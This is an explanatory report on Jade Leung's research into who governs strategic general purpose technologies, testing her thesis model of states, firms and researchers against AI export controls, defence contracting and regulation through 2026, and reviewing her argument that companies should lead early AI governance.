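# Jade Leung's research on who governs emerging technologies

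## Leung's role at GovAI and the model in the thesis

Jade Leung is a researcher and government adviser on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the norms, processes and institutions that steer how people build and use it. Leung helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group at the University of Oxford, and was its first Head of Research and Partnerships, according to GovAI's staff profile *Jade Leung*. Leung then took posts at OpenAI and in the British government. The latest are Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, and adviser on security with the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

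Allan Dafoe, then an Oxford associate professor working on the international politics of AI, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford institute that studied large risks to humanity's future. GovAI says it succeeded two earlier groups, one at Yale and one at Oxford, and became an independent non-profit in 2021. In its report on 2018, GovAI counted five full-time researchers and listed Leung and Markus Anderljung as recent hires who together filled one and a half project manager posts. A year later it had seven core researchers, 16 affiliates and collaborators, and its first doctoral graduate, Leung. Most of its money came from philanthropy, chiefly from the Open Philanthropy Project.

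Leung's doctoral thesis grew out of this setting and owes a good deal to GovAI's thinking. In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) asked whether the struggle over a powerful new technology follows a pattern regular enough to predict the politics of AI. Duncan Snidal, a scholar of international institutions, supervised the thesis, which Leung submitted in July 2019 for a doctorate in international relations. The examiners were Dafoe, the head of GovAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Dafoe had already assessed the work at an earlier stage with the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, and Leung credits those discussions with shaping its central concept.

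Leung explained why she looked at history on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), in the month she submitted her thesis. Powerful countries and firms were competing over AI, she said, and competition pushes actors to take bigger risks than they otherwise would and to neglect the common good. Such countries and firms had competed over technologies before, and she wanted to know how that had gone.

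Scholars of international relations had argued since the 1970s about whether large multinational firms were eroding the state. Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) became the standard text for the view that they were, and Susan Strange later described states as the "handmaidens of firms". Scholars who held this view usually pointed to a race to the bottom, in which firms that could settle anywhere played governments off against each other, and governments bent their taxes and rules to attract them. Others replied that states had changed their role without losing their power. They argued that governments let firms write standards or run services because this suited the governments, which could take the authority back. Vernon moved some way towards this position ten years after his book, having found that governments were better informed and had more ways of getting capital, technology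 and market access out of companies.

Leung stands between the two. Some of the evidence in the thesis supports the erosion view. The US Defense Department accounted for 40% of American spending on research and development in 1987 and less than 20% in 2013, and by 2016 the most innovative American companies got less than 2% of their sales from Defense Department contracts. But firms still operate under laws that only a state can make, and firms and states each need things the other has. Leung adds that the balance between them depends on the age of the technology, and includes researchers, whom this literature had mostly left out. Earlier writers saw scientists either as impartial experts who advise governments or as professionals who look after their pay and conditions. Leung treats them as both, with political interests of their own.

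### What counts as a strategic general purpose technology

Leung expects the pattern only with a narrow class of technologies, which she calls strategic general purpose technologies. These have very broad uses, the potential for vast economic value and a substantial effect on national security. In her argument, each of these properties draws in one of the actors.

Leung requires that developers themselves be able to capture a technology's economic value, because that value attracts firms. A transport network may enrich a whole country in the long run, but it earns its builder too little for private companies to build it on their own initiative, so it falls outside the definition.

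The state gets involved when a technology matters to security, and either of two things is enough to make it matter. The technology may have military value, as satellites did for reconnaissance in the Cold War. Or it may create risks, because someone could use it to do harm, it could fail by accident, or it could do slower damage by changing the conditions under which everyone acts, for instance when rivals all skimp on safety because none can risk being the first to take more care.

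Economists coined the phrase "general purpose technology" for technologies like electricity and computers, which change production across a whole economy over decades. Researchers stay involved because new uses keep appearing, so early-stage research still matters long after the first products reach the market. This breadth of use also makes the technology dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or product serves civilian and military ends. Firms and the state therefore both have a stake in it, and most of the politics follows from that shared stake.

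Leung rated seven candidates as high, moderate or low on each property, but marked nanotechnology "unclear" on two. Nuclear technology scored low on breadth, and lasers and microprocessors scored low on security. Aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography scored highest and became the case studies. The ratings are judgements, and the low security score for microprocessors is hard to reconcile with the prominence of electronics in Leung's own account of American military strength. Someone who scored the candidates differently would have chosen different case studies to test the model.

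### Actors, resources and phases

The model is based on the strategic choice approach from political science, which explains outcomes by what actors want and believe and by the actions and information available to them.

Leung gives each actor simple goals and holds them constant throughout. The state, meaning the national government, wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit and care about military uses only as a market. Researchers want to pursue research, out of a mixture of curiosity and desire for prestige and money, and they expect to do so openly.

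Leung defines researchers as people in academic and non-profit institutions, but elsewhere in the thesis they are often employees of firms. Leung's main example of researchers' influence over AI is staff protest inside AI companies. An engineer at a large AI laboratory is therefore a researcher in much of the argument, even though the formal definition would make that engineer part of the firm.

Four things then help or hinder each actor, and here the actors do change as the technology matures:

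- **Research funding** is a resource for the state and for firms. For researchers it is a constraint, because the money comes with conditions: public grants carry legal requirements, and private money may limit basic research or open publication. The state pays first, since it tolerates more risk, and firms take over once profits look likely.
- **Innovation capacity**, the ability to push the technology forward, is a resource for all three at the start. It then gathers in firms, which build up infrastructure and proprietary technology while the state falls behind and the work shifts from discovery to products.
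- **The legislative environment** is a resource for the state and a constraint on the other two. It tightens with time, because specific products and institutions now exist for a law to target.
- **Public concern** constrains the state, which has to answer to citizens, and firms, whose customers and employees are members of the public. Researchers can often use it as a resource, since they can speak for a common interest in knowledge. As the technology spreads, the constraint on states and firms grows.

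The changes happen over a life cycle of three phases. In the first, *emergence and promise*, several discoveries combine to open a field whose potential nobody can yet measure. Government funds most of the work, and universities and government laboratories carry it out. The second phase begins as the first private firms appear, patents increase and private capital flows in.

That phase is *commercialisation and proliferation*. Start-ups multiply, production gets cheaper, and supply chains and research communities spread across borders. Armed forces try to adopt the technology, often after somebody has used it successfully in combat. Other countries catch up, so the original leader's lead shrinks. People also begin to worry about misuse.

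The third phase, *consolidation and contestation*, combines two developments that need not have the same cause. A few firms come to dominate the market, with fewer new companies and more mergers. Meanwhile, friction between firms and the state gets worse, typically after a sudden event, such as a conspicuous accident or misuse, that frightens the public and gives governments the momentum to regulate. Leung adds that such an event is usual but not necessary. This makes the model more realistic, but it also makes it harder to date the start of the third phase and so to place a current technology in the cycle.

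### The seven relationships

Leung derives two kinds of relationship from these parts. A *synergy* arises when two actors have aligned goals and complementary resources or constraints, as when one has money and the other has ideas. A *conflict* arises when their goals clash and at least one of them has the means to hinder the other; without those means, the clash has no political effect.

| Actors | Type | What happens | As the technology matures |
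|---|---|---|---|
| State and firms | Synergy | The state relies on firms for advanced commercial technology | Strengthens |
| State and firms | Conflict | The state tries to stop firms from spreading the technology | Strengthens |
| State and firms | Conflict | Firms face public backlash for selling to the state | Strengthens |
| State and researchers | Synergy | The state funds and supports research | Weakens |
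| State and researchers | Conflict | The state tries to stop researchers from spreading knowledge and talent | Strengthens |
| Firms and researchers | Synergy | Firms fund and support research | Strengthens |
| Firms and researchers | Conflict | Researchers object to firms' conduct on ethical and social grounds | Strengthens |

Six of the seven relationships strengthen. This is a weakness if the table is read loosely, because almost any busy period in a technology's history will show more cooperation and more conflict than the one before. The model is more informative where it predicts a particular issue between a particular pair. The one relationship that weakens is useful for the same reason, since it would count against Leung if state funding stayed central to research in a mature technology. The model predicts a backlash over sales to the state only for firms that the public watches closely,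 so a little-known defence supplier can sell to the military without one.

The second row is worth working through, because Leung's expectations about government control of AI lean on it heavily. Suppose that a company makes a navigation component that works equally well in a delivery van and in a missile. (The example is only an illustration; Leung states the logic in general terms.)

In the first phase, a university group works on the idea with government money, and both the state and the researchers want it to succeed. Officials may already worry about foreign rivals, but there is no company yet, and no product or exporter to regulate.

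By the second phase the company exists and wants to grow. Its home market is limited, so it needs foreign customers, foreign suppliers and perhaps a joint venture abroad. Its goals now clash with the state's, because each foreign sale brings the company profit, but the defence ministry worries that the component could end up in an adversary's missile or with a group that no treaty binds. The second half of the definition holds too, because only the state can make laws that forbid, license or permit the export.

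The conflict between the company and the state gets worse as the technology succeeds commercially. The company loses more from a restriction when its market is larger. The state also has more to fear, because other countries are building up their own capabilities and the military uses are no longer speculative. It can use the law more easily, too, once there are known products and a few large firms to regulate. If an accident or an attack then alarms the public, politicians who were reluctant to hurt a national champion have a reason to act. Leung points to export controls, the rules that forbid or license transfers to foreigners, as the clearest historical example of this conflict. For years the US Defense Department wanted the strongest possible barriers against technology leaking to the Soviet bloc, and was willing to sacrifice American exporters' sales and allies' commercial interests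 to get them.

Leung's claim is about the state's inclination to control a technology, which can grow even as controls become less effective. Once a technology has spread to many countries, a ban at home may do little except hand the market to foreign competitors. A sensible government would then relax its controls, but that does not refute a claim about what states are inclined to do. Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer also argued, in a 2019 article for *War on the Rocks* that GovAI summarised in its report for that year, that export controls suit technologies like AI poorly unless governments use them with care.

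A harder problem is that the state in this example has three incompatible aims. It wants the company to grow, because that contributes to economic growth. It wants to buy the component for its own forces, and this dependence (the first row of the table) strengthens over the same period as the conflict. It also wants to keep the component in the country. Leung gives the direction of each pressure but no weights, so the model cannot be used to determine which is strongest in a given year. The model also leaves out part of the firm's response. A firm that the military cannot do without has considerable bargaining power, but the model treats the law as something that states use and firms endure, although Leung notes in passing that companies lobby and help write international trade rules.

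Leung acknowledges that the model began with the existing literature and "general intuition", and that the historical cases then both corroborated it and prompted refinements. This is a normal way to build a theory, but because the three cases helped to shape the model, they cannot count as a fully independent test of it. AI up to 2019 is not independent evidence either, because Leung started from the competition over AI and generalised it to find comparable history. All the case studies are American. Leung chose them because the United States led in these industries and because their history there was long enough to show every phase. The cleanest test is what governments, firms and researchers have done about AI since July 2019.

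## The predictions about AI and what has happened since

In 2019 Leung classed AI as a civilian-first technology, one that began in civilian research and business. She placed it in the second phase of the life cycle. The first phase was long, included two "AI winters" when progress stalled and funding fell, and ended in 2012. From 2013 companies turned the results of deep learning into products. The number of active AI start-ups more than doubled between January 2015 and January 2018, and venture capital investment in AI rose almost fivefold from 2013 to 2017.

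The civilian-first label is debatable. By Leung's own account, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for most American AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s, and cuts in state funding helped to cause both AI winters. Leung calls AI civilian-first on the grounds that academics supplied the main ideas and the military's interest came and went. That interest became central only in 2014, when the Pentagon adopted a strategy of staying ahead of its rivals through autonomous systems. The label matters because, in Leung's model, a state initially values a civilian-first technology for economic growth and worries about military power and risk later.

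Leung predicted that the American state would use tools such as export controls to constrain AI firms and researchers, that firms would divide over whether to work with the state, and that researchers would lose influence. She called these predictions deliberately conservative. They assume that AI will follow the pattern she found in her three historical cases, and she chose them because they contradicted common claims that companies were too big to regulate and that engineers were powerful enough to stop their employers.

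She also listed ways AI might be exceptional. Firms might become richer and more powerful than any before them. Rivalry with China might let the state direct its industry far more successfully than in the past. Researchers might gain influence by being unusually international and committed to a mission. These caveats are reasonable, but anyone who accepts all of them can explain away almost any result, so a test of the predictions has to set them aside. The verdicts below are editorial judgements, not Leung's.

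### Export controls

Leung expected the US government to treat AI increasingly as a security matter and to try to keep the technology, knowledge and skilled people away from its adversaries, above all China. Part of this was easy to predict, because the Commerce Department had announced in November 2018 that it was considering controls on "emerging technologies", and the longest part of its list covered AI, from neural networks and computer vision to AI chips. Leung's riskier prediction was that controls would work poorly on software, as they had on encryption products, and that firms and researchers would resist them.

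Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, gave two conditions for an export control to work. The countries that impose it must supply enough of the product for their refusal to sell it to matter, and the product must be easy to stop, which is more likely if it is large and leaves through a few ports. Most of AI meets neither condition, since many countries have the components and an algorithm fits on a thumb drive. People's know-how is even harder to control. More than half of the top AI talent working in the United States was foreign, so a rule that drove those people out could strengthen America's competitors. The article made one "notable exception" for the equipment and expertise needed to design and make AI processors, where a few democracies still had an edge.

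That exception became the centre of American policy. The first control on AI software after the 2018 notice came in January 2020 and covered only programs that automate the analysis of geospatial images. Since October 2022, by contrast, the government has repeatedly widened its controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the progress as coming "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered, worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

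The Trump administration later approved limited sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip better than the domestic ones available to Chinese labs. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Beijing discouraged its labs from buying it, to push demand towards Chinese chips. This doesn't fit a simple account in which one state withholds what another wants.

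In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, tightened the controls again to cover rented computing. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still use one over the internet, in a data centre in a third country. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) had pointed out this loophole and warned that closing it might hurt research at American universities. The new rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers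 have 90 days to get a licence. The rule should spare most American university research because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing limits on shipments.

Controls on hardware therefore share some of the weakness that Leung saw in controls on software. A chip is a physical object with few makers, so it meets the conditions of the 2019 article far better than an algorithm does. But people can smuggle chips, or use their computing power from another country. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls will largely fail, because of smuggling and because AI progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws a similar lesson from CoCom, through which Western countries coordinated their controls on the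 Soviet bloc. The list of controlled goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union got key technologies anyway. The rule on remote access is a similar expansion, since a government that began by policing shipments must now also find out who is renting computers in other countries.

Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that the controls backfired by pushing China to build cheaper, open models of its own. They point out that Chinese models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. This is evidence that developers like cheap open models, but it is weak evidence of how good Chinese models would now be if their makers had been able to buy every chip they wanted. Controls that leak may still delay a competitor,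 which is usually all that the Cold War controls could do.

The government also tried to control models directly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Officials worried that users might bypass the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company said it disagreed with the government's handling of the matter, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government lifted the controls about three weeks later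 and had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the reversal to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, in a statement carried by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

This episode complicates Leung's comparison with encryption. Anyone with a copy of an encryption program can run it, so a ban comes too late once copies are abroad. Anthropic's customers never receive its models; they send requests to the computers that run them, and the company can cut off access. The order therefore worked at once, but it took the models away from American users too. The order would have achieved nothing against a model whose weights were already public. The November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, which suggests that the government prefers to apply its standing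 controls to hardware.

China restricts exports of some AI technologies too. In August 2020 it added several to its list of controlled exports, including software that recommends content based on users' data. The Trump administration had just ordered the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to give up the app in the United States, and the new controls gave Beijing a say over any sale. Leung studied only American cases, so China's similar move is some evidence that the pattern is more general, although China may just have been responding to American pressure on its companies.

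### Firms and the military

In 2018 many observers expected the technology industry to refuse defence work on principle, mainly because of Project Maven. The Pentagon had set up Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning, beginning with software to process drone video. In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was a contractor. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and days later it published principles that ruled out AI weapons. In October it stopped bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, citing those principles, though it also said that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the work.

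Leung predicted that a few well-known companies might refuse to work with the state, but that firms the public rarely notices, or that have long sold to the military, would supply what it wanted. Her examples of these suppliers included BAE Systems, Booz Allen Hamilton and Raytheon, along with Anduril, a newer defence company that had begun work on Maven.

The most visible AI companies did become suppliers. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. That summer the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Leung correctly predicted that the state would find willing firms, but she was wrong about which ones, and she could have anticipated this from her own evidence. In 2018 Amazon kept selling facial recognition to government customers and Microsoft kept its contracts with the US immigration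 authorities, despite objections from employees at both companies. Leung used these examples to show that staff protests often fail, but they also show that a famous company can take government work and withstand the criticism. Her account of the pressures on firms has proved more accurate. She expected competition with China to pull companies towards defence, and Google attributed its policy change partly to global competition for leadership in AI.

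The sharpest conflict was with Anthropic, which had already agreed to sell to the military. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Negotiations failed, and in February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation removes Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and bars defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

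Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

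Anthropic belongs to neither of Leung's two groups, since it was willing to serve the state but not on the state's terms. The court's reasoning also suggests that the more the state depends on an AI product, the more it has to fear from the supplier, a connection missing from Leung's model. An AI company can keep changing a system that the armed forces rely on, whereas the maker of an aircraft part has no further say over it after the sale. Leung's table lists the state's reliance on firms as a synergy, separate from every conflict between them, but in this case that reliance helped cause the conflict.

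### Researchers and the reach of the law

Leung thought the success of the Maven protest might prove an anomaly, as might that of the staff objections to Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google largely abandoned in late 2018. She expected researchers to lose influence as firms funded more of the research and built their own capacity to innovate. AI experts had bargaining power in 2019 because they were scarce, but more people were training in the field. She also expected national security law to restrict researchers' movements and their ability to exchange work.

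The prediction is hard to assess because Leung's evidence for it comes almost entirely from employees of large companies, who fall outside her formal definition of researchers. The argument about funding fits academics, who depend on outside money and have few ways to put pressure on a company. Employees can resign and take their skills to a rival, so they keep their leverage as long as companies compete to hire them.

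OpenAI's employees showed how strong that leverage can be in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the roughly 770 staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. But these employees wanted the same thing as the company's main investors. Staff who opposed their employer's business had less success. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped the weapons pledge that the Maven protesters had won. Leung's prediction looks right on the narrower question of whether employees can veto government contracts.

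Researchers had more effect when they took their concerns to the public. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the month before, after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, and had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would release most former staff from them. This was a real concession, but it concerned terms of employment, and neither resignation is known to have stopped a project. Still, Leung treats public concern as a resource for researchers in her model, and expects it to hold steady as their other resources decline.

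Legal restrictions on researchers have begun to appear. Leung had named "deemed exports" as one likely form. Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic applied to the company's own foreign employees. Up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American labs are foreign-born, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, but many of these staff are citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed export rule does not cover. Their claim that such a ban shuts most engineers at American labs out of their own best models is therefore overstated. Even so, a few weeks of the ban confirmed the 2019 article's concern that controls on people would damage the country's own research.

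Leung also expected softer restraints, such as review of research before publication. The nearest equivalent for AI is a 30-day review of new models for cyber risks before release, which Graylin and Rosenwasser trace to an executive order of June 2026. It is voluntary, like an early-1980s scheme under which American cryptographers could send their papers to the National Security Agency before publishing them, but it covers companies' products rather than researchers' papers.

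Leung's broader prediction, that legislation would increasingly constrain AI firms, has been less accurate at the federal level. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The June 2026 order that set up the voluntary review of models specified that it did not create any licensing of AI.

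Some American states, however, moved to regulate AI. California's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models came into force in January 2026, New York's takes effect in 2027, and the Illinois legislature passed a bill in May 2026. Leung's model does not account for this division between state and federal governments because it treats government as a single national body. Some in the industry also supported regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding tests before release and for government power to block unsafe models.

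Federal constraints have come mostly through powers over trade and defence: the chip rules, the letter to Anthropic and the supply chain designation. Leung described this part of the state's behaviour best. She expected rivalry with China to bring tighter control, and in matters of security it has. The rivalry has also been a leading argument against regulating AI at home, on the grounds that rules would slow American companies and let Chinese ones get ahead. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China already requires a security assessment before any AI model is released to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025.

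## The case for company leadership and Leung's later work on regulation

In the thesis, Leung predicted that states would increasingly constrain AI companies. In 2018, while still writing it, she argued at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, that those companies should lead the early governance of AI. The transcript appeared as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019). The two positions are compatible, since a person can expect governments to step in and still doubt that they will do it well.

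### The argument of the 2018 talk

Leung began by saying that governance must steer actors towards solving a global collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party is tempted not to. For AI, the goal is "robust, safe, and beneficial" development and use. Leung admitted that nobody yet knew how safe was safe enough or how to share the benefits, so she proposed intermediate goals, such as keeping the rules flexible enough to change with new information and giving enough groups a voice.

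Somebody also has to do the work of governance, which includes setting rules, agreeing on facts and measurements, getting commitments and the money to carry them out, and checking that people keep their promises. Much of this work needs no legislation, so Leung could ask who was best placed to start it.

Leung granted the usual case for states: they have unique political authority, only they can pass laws, and they have an explicit duty to provide public goods. But she doubted that they could use these advantages well, because AI crosses borders while a national law applies only within one country. Laws also treat a technology as fixed, so they soon go out of date. Governments lack the expertise to judge where an uncertain technology is heading, so they either restrict it early out of fear or do too little too late.

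Leung thinks companies have fewer of these problems. They make most of the breakthroughs, so they employ the experts and see new results first. That lets them anticipate where the technology may go and adapt their rules to it. They also already operate across borders, with staff, suppliers and customers in many countries.

None of this shows that companies would use their abilities for the public good. Leung did not claim that they were kind; she assumed only that they wanted profit, and gave several reasons why profit might lead them to behave well:

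- **Bad regulation is expensive.** American biotechnology companies had lost money to blanket bans and export controls. A company that reduces the harm it causes may persuade the government to leave it alone.
- **Public opinion affects revenue.** Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all recently faced protests over their uses of AI, and a company that offends the public can lose customers and staff.
- **Companies need a stable world.** If advanced AI wrecked markets or political systems, AI companies would suffer too.

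Leung added that companies already do a good deal of governance under other names. In her best example, companies that make DNA to order began screening orders for signs of malicious use, and the US government adopted screening as policy a couple of years later. The case supports her claim that companies can spot a danger early and design a workable check. But the federal guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary, so a company could still skip screening to save money.

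Her example from cryptography is weaker. IBM and RSA Security did much of the early work on strong encryption products, and Leung said that much of it became American standards and then spread through world markets. But the government had invited proposals for a national encryption standard in the 1970s, and the National Security Agency influenced IBM's design before the government adopted it. Leung also pointed to companies that voluntarily publish their carbon emissions and climate risks. This helps outsiders check on a company but does not oblige it to emit less.

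Leung used "leading" to mean that companies should go first and show others what good governance looks like. She said that they could not do everything. Only governments can legislate, and independent organisations are often better at checking whether companies comply. She wanted a system that was "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable".

### Do profit and the public interest coincide?

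Leung's argument about incentives depends on the governments she considers ill-equipped, because a company has a reason to forestall regulation only if it expects regulation. Leung could reply that companies have the most reason to forestall rules from clumsy governments, because those rules cost the most. But a company can also forestall rules by lobbying against them, and that may be cheaper than making its products safer.

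Suppose, for illustration, that a safety test would delay a new model, cost its maker $100 million in lost sales and prevent an expected $500 million of harm. Society would gain from the test, but if the maker would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, testing would save it only $50 million. The test is profitable only if the company would bear more than a fifth of the harm. Leung's case therefore depends on customers, employees and governments being able to impose costs that large. When an audience member asked why companies had not fixed biased algorithms, she similarly said that the pressure had not been strong enough, partly because people disagreed about how to measure bias.

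Competition makes this harder. If one company delays its model to test it and a competitor does not, the careful company loses customers and the public still faces the competitor's untested model. This is a collective action problem among the companies themselves, so their expertise does not solve it unless they can also trust each other to hold back. Their interest in a stable world does not solve it either, because a company that takes a risk keeps the profit but shares any resulting disaster with everyone else.

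Markus Anderljung, a colleague of Leung's at GovAI, discussed companies' incentives two or three years later in the comments on the EA Forum's copy of Leung's talk. He agreed that companies have some incentives to act in the public interest and that outsiders can strengthen them. He was not sure that these outweigh companies' other incentives, and he did not think Leung had claimed in 2018 that they did.

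Anderljung also thought circumstances had changed. The European Commission had by then proposed a broad AI law, the press and politicians were paying more attention, and people had a better idea of what sensible policy would be. He took this as evidence against the claims that states were badly placed and that companies were better placed. Since governments were going to act anyway, he wanted to steer them in a good direction.

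His most useful point was that the question is too broad. Companies may well be best placed to help develop technical standards that legislators can use later. He would not expect them to be the best source of advice on updating American antitrust law, which limits their market power. This distinction keeps the strongest part of Leung's case, the companies' technical knowledge, but applies it only to tasks where they have less to gain from a bad answer. Even technical standards can favour the company that writes them, so somebody else still has to review them.

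Another commenter accused Leung of attacking a straw man, arguing that regulation need not be a list of rigid rules. Citing the British regulators of nuclear power and fertility treatment, the commenter said a government can set broad principles and let experts fill in the details, require companies to show that they have taken suitable precautions, or make senior managers legally responsible. This is a good answer to the complaint that laws go out of date, because a duty to prove that a product is safe can outlast any particular product. The complaint about expertise remains, since the regulator still has to judge the proof.

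A third commenter suggested self-regulatory organisations as an extension of Leung's position. One example is FINRA, an American industry body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers and is supervised by a government agency. Such a body could bind competitors to the same rule, which no company can do alone, but the government would have to give it the power to punish members.

There was also disagreement about legitimacy. One commenter thought Leung had conceded too much to states, and argued that companies earn a say through their expertise and through customers who freely choose their products, as when a large shipping company advises on standards for ports. The analogy is imperfect because AI affects many people who never chose to buy it. An audience member had pointed out that AI labs are not democratic. Leung replied that one might accept less democracy in exchange for speed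 and better-designed rules. She added that only a handful of labs were critically important, so outsiders could try to influence their founders, but she had no answer to what the public could do if a lab went wrong.

Events since then give some support to Anderljung's doubts. Google dropped its 2018 pledge on AI weapons as competition grew. In February 2026 Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. It cited the speed of progress and of its competitors. Both promises were examples of companies going first, but the companies dropped them once they became hard to keep, and no law required otherwise.

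### Self-governance as a first stage

In the July 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Leung said that "it's not sufficient to have companies governing themselves". She thought governments should watch for gaps in companies' own policies and eventually turn voluntary norms into law. She did not think it was time for detailed AI policies yet, but she wanted governments to prepare by building up their knowledge and their relationships with researchers and companies.

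In the talk, Leung treated company leadership as an early stage. She wanted to delay legislation partly because early rules tend to stick. She also thought that careful law is hard to write just after a frightening event, which is what usually triggers regulation in her model. But if a government waits for good information, such an event may happen before it legislates. Leung acknowledged this timing problem but offered no test for when to act.

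In the interview, Leung also qualified her hopes for companies. She thought developers should be responsible for the effects of AI in proportion to their ability to shape it, but said the private sector did not then work that way. Some founders had made sincere-sounding commitments to safety, but she called reliance on their good character "not a very robust strategy". She wanted the public to reward companies' efforts instead of dismissing them all as public relations, while civil society groups and public institutions checked whether the companies did what they said. She also worried that people in her field spent too much time on private labs, partly because they found them more congenial than governments.

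GovAI's Windfall Clause is the kind of voluntary step Leung had in mind. Before it knows whether it will build very advanced AI, a company promises to give away part of any profits above an extremely high threshold. The money might reduce inequality, support people who lose their jobs to AI or fund a universal basic income. A company gives up little by promising early, because most companies do not expect to reach the threshold. But keeping the promise would be expensive, and a company that had reached the threshold could afford a long legal fight to escape it, so the clause needs courts that can enforce it. The clause also deals only with sharing the profits from AI, not with whether the AI is safe.

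### OpenAI and two papers on regulation

Leung joined OpenAI, apparently in 2021, as an adviser on governance and policy, and became its Governance Lead around 2022. Her OECD profile gives both titles. Her team worked on safety standards, international cooperation and ways to regulate the most advanced systems, according to the AI Summit London's speaker page.

While she was there, she co-wrote two papers that GovAI features in her profile. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Leung and more than 20 others, is about "frontier" models, which it defines as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities can spread quickly to other people.

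The paper proposes three parts of a regulatory system:

1. **Standards.** Experts and governments would work out what developers must do. The paper's initial list includes assessing a model's risks before release, letting outsiders examine it, basing the decision to release on the results, and continuing to watch for problems afterwards.
2. **Registration and reporting.** Developers would tell regulators what they were building, so that officials did not have to depend on news reports and product launches.
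3. **Enforcement.** Governments could give a supervisory body the power to punish violations, or require a licence to develop or release the most capable models.

"Frontier AI Regulation" calls self-regulation by the industry an important first step, but concludes that governments will have to help create standards and make companies follow them. Leung described a similar sequence in her 2019 interview, but the paper adds concrete proposals for law. She has not described it as a retreat from her 2018 talk, though it could be read that way. According to the paper, its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim and do not speak for their employers. Leung was nonetheless willing to put her name to a case for binding regulation while she worked at an AI company.

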